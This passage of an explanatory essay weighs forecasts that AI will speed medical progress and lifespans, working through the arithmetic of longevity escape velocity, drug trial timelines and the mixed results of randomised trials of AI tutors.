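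The CRISPR example benefits from hindsight, since biologists in 1990 had thousands of curiosities to study and couldn't have known that this one would matter. The arithmetic is also generous. If the big discoveries drive half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace, total progress speeds up only 5.5-fold, and a century of progress takes 18 years. Amodei can reply that the rest of medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries. But in heart disease, a 24-fold rise in published trials left the years of life saved annually almost unchanged.

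Amodei also thinks human lifespans could double to 150 years. He reasons that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling in a compressed century would be "on trend" (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*). At Davos in January 2025, he said AI might achieve this in five to ten years (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*).

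The doubling of life expectancy is the weakest part of the forecast. The first doubling added 35 years, largely by saving children, and a second would have to add 75 years in countries where few children die. A more natural reading of "a century of progress" is a hundred years of gains at the pace of the record for women's life expectancy, which would still be astonishing in a decade. That would add 24 years at the long-run rate, or 15 at the 2009–2019 rate, and raise the record from about 87 to between 102 and 111.

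Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to the interviewer's introduction to a June interview, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (2026), he believes AI will help cure every disease within a decade. Hassabis's own wording was a little more modest in an August post quoted in the blog entry *Cure all disease* (2026). He said he wants AI to help "finally cure diseases like cancer" and plans to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind.

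### The arithmetic of escape velocity

Kurzweil's forecast of longevity escape velocity between 2029 and 2035 requires medicine to add a year to people's remaining life expectancy for each year they live. Because an adult's risk of dying rises by roughly 10% with each birthday, death rates at every adult age would have to fall by 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, every year. A person turning 66 would then face the same risk of dying that 65-year-olds had faced a year earlier.

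| Yearly fall in adult death rates | Life expectancy gained per decade | Time for death rates to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.5 years | 46 years |
| 3% | 3 years | 23 years |
| 5% | 5 years | 14 years |
| 9.5% | 10 years | 7 years |

In good decades, death rates in the leading countries have fallen by between 1% and 2% a year. To reach escape velocity, they would have to fall about six times as fast as the best sustained rate so far. Even the unusual 4.6% drop in the American death rate in 2025 was only half the yearly drop needed.

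A person at escape velocity would still die eventually, because their risk of death would stop rising but wouldn't fall to zero. Someone whose chance of dying stayed at 1% a year would live another 100 years on average. An 85-year-old Swedish woman whose risk stayed at its 2018 level of 7% would live about 14 more years, roughly twice as long as she could expect if death rates at each age stayed as they were in 2018. In both cases, death rates would have to keep falling at the same pace for all that time.

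The same rule shows why curing diseases one by one would not be enough. Suppose a disease causes a quarter of deaths at every adult age, as cancer very roughly does in rich countries. Curing it would produce a one-time gain of ln(1/0.75)/0.1, or 2.9 years. Escape velocity requires a gain of that size every three years. Curing whatever causes 90% of adult deaths would add 23 years, about the same as the more generous version of Amodei's compressed century. If that happened within ten years, life expectancy would rise faster than escape velocity requires, but only until the cures ran out. To add 75 years, adult death rates would have to fall about 1,800-fold. Nobody has seen changes nearly this large, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

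Some forecasters expect a smaller gain in life expectancy than Amodei does, but still a large one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that a panel of experts foresaw a 10-year jump in life expectancy if AI progresses rapidly. In a rich country, that would take a 63% fall in adult death rates. Spread over fifty years, this is a fall of 2% a year, barely faster than in a good decade in the past. Over fifteen years, it is 6.5% a year, which no country has come close to sustaining. So when the gain arrives matters at least as much as its size. The forecast is conditional, so someone could accept it and still doubt that AI will progress that fast.

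### From a discovery to fewer deaths

A drug passes through several stages before it changes a country's death rate, and AI can speed up some of them much more than others.

| Stage | What AI could speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target in the body | Searching biological data for causes of disease | Experiments on cells and animals |
| Designing a compound | Most of the search | Making the compound and checking it in a laboratory |
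| Trials on people | Picking better candidates, finding suitable patients | Waiting for patients to recover, fall ill or die |
| Approval | Preparing and checking documents | Regulators' decisions |
| Use by millions | Diagnosis, reminders, advice to doctors | Cost, clinics and habits |
| Fewer deaths | Nothing | The years that untreated patients would have lived anyway |

In Business Chief's *Inside Google Deepmind's CEO's Plans For The Future of AI*, Hassabis says developing a drug takes ten years on average and succeeds about 10% of the time. According to Fortune (2026), he hopes to make the search for drugs "1,000 times more efficient" by moving it from laboratories to computers. This would shorten development less than that figure suggests, because if finding a compound takes three of the ten years, cutting that to a day still leaves seven. Raising the success rate could matter more,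 because going from 10% to 30% would triple the number of new drugs from the same number of trials.

Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that Hassabis expects a complete system for designing drugs within five to ten years and regards the regulatory stage as the bigger challenge. That is hard to reconcile with curing every disease within a decade, since a compound designed near the end of the decade would still have to go through trials. The early stages have also been slow at his own company, Isomorphic. Fortune (2025) reported that it was preparing for its first human trials in July 2025. In February 2026 its cancer drugs were still in preclinical tests, and it hoped to begin human trials by the end of the year.

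Another company, Insilico Medicine, has got further. In 2025 the journal *Nature Medicine* published a trial of its drug rentosertib in 71 people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI had helped to find both the drug's target and the molecule itself. After 12 weeks, patients taking 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. It can't show whether the drug makes anyone live longer.

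Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, and he points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. The statistics partly support him. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group to detect an effect reliably, where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. That is 1,600 patients per group for an effect of 0.1 but only 64 for an effect of 0.5.

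COVID-19 was an unusually favourable case, though, because in a pandemic enough people catch the disease within months to show whether a vaccine prevents it. Testing a drug that prevents heart attacks in 60-year-olds takes longer, even if the drug works well, because researchers must wait for enough heart attacks to occur. Amodei concedes that this problem is worst for drugs against ageing, which takes decades, and he hopes that better laboratory and animal models will reduce the need for long trials. Researchers can also measure a stand-in such as cholesterol instead of deaths, but regulators then risk approving a drug that improves the stand-in without preventing any deaths.

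Even an excellent drug has to come into use before it can extend lives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the pace of adoption depends on how quickly people and organisations change, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so rapid invention need not bring rapid effects. Amodei had already argued that medicine is an exception, because patients generally do get drugs once they exist. HIV drugs support his view, since they cut deaths almost at once. People with AIDS were dying and wanted them immediately. Statins fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better, because they took years to come into wide use among people whose high cholesterol didn't make them feel ill.

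Because treatments spread slowly, AI could also help by bringing existing ones to more people. Most of the American gain in life expectancy between 1990 and 2015 probably came from wider use of what doctors already knew. Using AI to find untreated high blood pressure and persuade people to take their tablets could raise life expectancy without any new drugs. This seems the most likely way for AI to affect death rates before the mid-2030s, since a drug that researchers began work on in 2026 would reach patients around 2036 at the usual pace. That is after the last of Kurzweil's dates for escape velocity, so his forecast depends on treatments that are in trials now or on drastically shorter trials.

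### Three trials of AI tutors

Forecasts about schools are vaguer, but the hope is that AI can match human tutors for much less money. One-to-one tutoring raises test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student per year. An AI tutor costs almost nothing per conversation. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results on whether AI tutoring works as well as human tutoring.

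*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone, and *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports one in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports the third, which tested the University of Maryland's own study assistant at the university.

| Place | Students | What the AI group got | How much they used it | Effect in standard deviations |
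|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes | Two teacher-led lessons a week with Gemini for eight weeks | 69% reached the intended 12 hours | +0.26 on a maths test |
| Tennessee | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | Khan Academy with an AI tutor in daily remedial sessions, over two school years | The median pupil messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a maths test |
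| Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors | An optional assistant on the course website for one term | About 15% used it at all | −0.37 in final grades, comparing sections of the same course |

In Sierra Leone, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. Google and Fab AI equate it to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries. That is a lot for eight weeks, partly because pupils in those countries typically progress by only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year. The 95% range for the gain is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. The other classes kept to their standard lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the devices, the work in pairs or the novelty. Pupils who were already good at maths benefited most. The trial's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who started one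 standard deviation above the average, but only 0.06 for one who started one below.

The Tennessee trial is the best guide to what happens when a school simply makes an AI tutor available. Almost all pupils tried it once, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Just 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The test gains were about what Khan Academy produces without AI, so practice alone could explain them. Its founder, Sal Khan, instead emphasises the gain of 0.14 that the trial implies for a full year of active participation (Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*). That is a reasonable figure for the whole programme, which costs about $15 per student a year, but it does not isolate the effect of the AI.

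The Maryland result is the hardest to believe. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only about 15% of students with access used the assistant. If it harmed only its users, they would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations each, enough to drop an average student to the bottom 1%. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Brendan Bartanen, 2026) argues that such a large effect from so little use isn't credible. It could have come from instructors changing how they taught when the assistant was available, or from chance differences between two groups of 15 instructors who marked their own students. When the comparison covered all courses, not just sections of the same course, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations and not statistically significant at the 5% level. The university's provost, a co-author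 of Liu's, told Palmer that the study had produced no clear findings.

### Why the results differ

The clearest difference is who decided when students would use the AI. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the tasks, put pupils in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. In Tennessee and Maryland, students had to ask for help themselves, and most didn't. The assistant in Maryland was also less of a tutor, because by the end of the term only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving them one.

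Another large trial supports this explanation. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design their own AI tools, such as coaches that question students about their reasoning or simulated clients to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would use the tools first. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally and by 0.32 when each student did. The range for the first estimate, 0.02 to 0.51, only just excludes zero. That estimate also leaves out ten class-terms in which students could have used AI during exams, under a rule that the researchers had not registered in advance. The rule is sensible, because a student who uses AI during an exam may score well without having learned anything.

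The AI's skill as a teacher doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American exam for graduate admissions, to AI tutors, human tutors or no tutor, and the AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. Getting children to keep using a tutor is harder. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading platform in American primary schools. According to Oreopoulos and Low, pupils used the platform for only minutes a week despite having time set aside for it, and adding human tutors to encourage pupils raised use but not achievement.

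Encouraging results also need to be checked for students who drop out. A British trial of AI revision for school science exams, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), found a gain of 0.33. But 31% of students never took the final test, and more students dropped out of the comparison group than the AI group.

If every 15-year-old in the OECD gained 0.26 standard deviations and kept the gain, PISA scores would rise by about 26 points, nearly as much as reading scores fell between 2015 and 2025. Nobody has shown that gains from AI tutors last for years or carry over to a broad international test. Tests written to match the lessons usually show larger effects than general ones. None of these trials is evidence about how many years people spend in school.

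### Where an effect would show first

AI would affect some statistics long before others. The dates below apply if useful treatments or teaching methods are already on the way, and the last column shows what is most likely to be mistaken for an effect of AI.

| Sign | Earliest likely date | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| More AI-designed drugs succeed in mid-stage and late trials | Late 2020s | Companies choosing easier diseases |
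| Deaths from one disease drop sharply | A year or two after a very effective drug comes into wide use | The end of an epidemic, or changes in how doctors record deaths |
| Adult death rates fall by 3% a year or more at most ages, in several leading countries | Early 2030s | Recovery from a pandemic |
| Women's record life expectancy rises by clearly more than 2.4 years a decade | Late 2030s | A new country taking the lead |
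| PISA scores rise across many countries | The 2029 round | Students trying harder on the test |
| Mean years of schooling rise faster | After 2036 | Changes in school-leaving laws years earlier |

The death rates of the leading countries are probably the most useful of these. If adult death rates fell by 3% a year instead of 1.5%, life expectancy would be about 0.8 years ahead of the old trend after five years. That gap is larger than the drop in life expectancy a bad flu winter usually causes, but smaller than the drop COVID-19 caused. A cure for a single common disease would show up even sooner in deaths from that disease, as the HIV drugs did.

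Mean years of schooling would be the last to change, since a pupil who was 15 in 2026 will not be counted until turning 25 in 2036. Enrolment could rise or fall within a year or two. AI might make studying easier and more rewarding, or it might lower the pay that a degree brings and lead some young people to leave education earlier.
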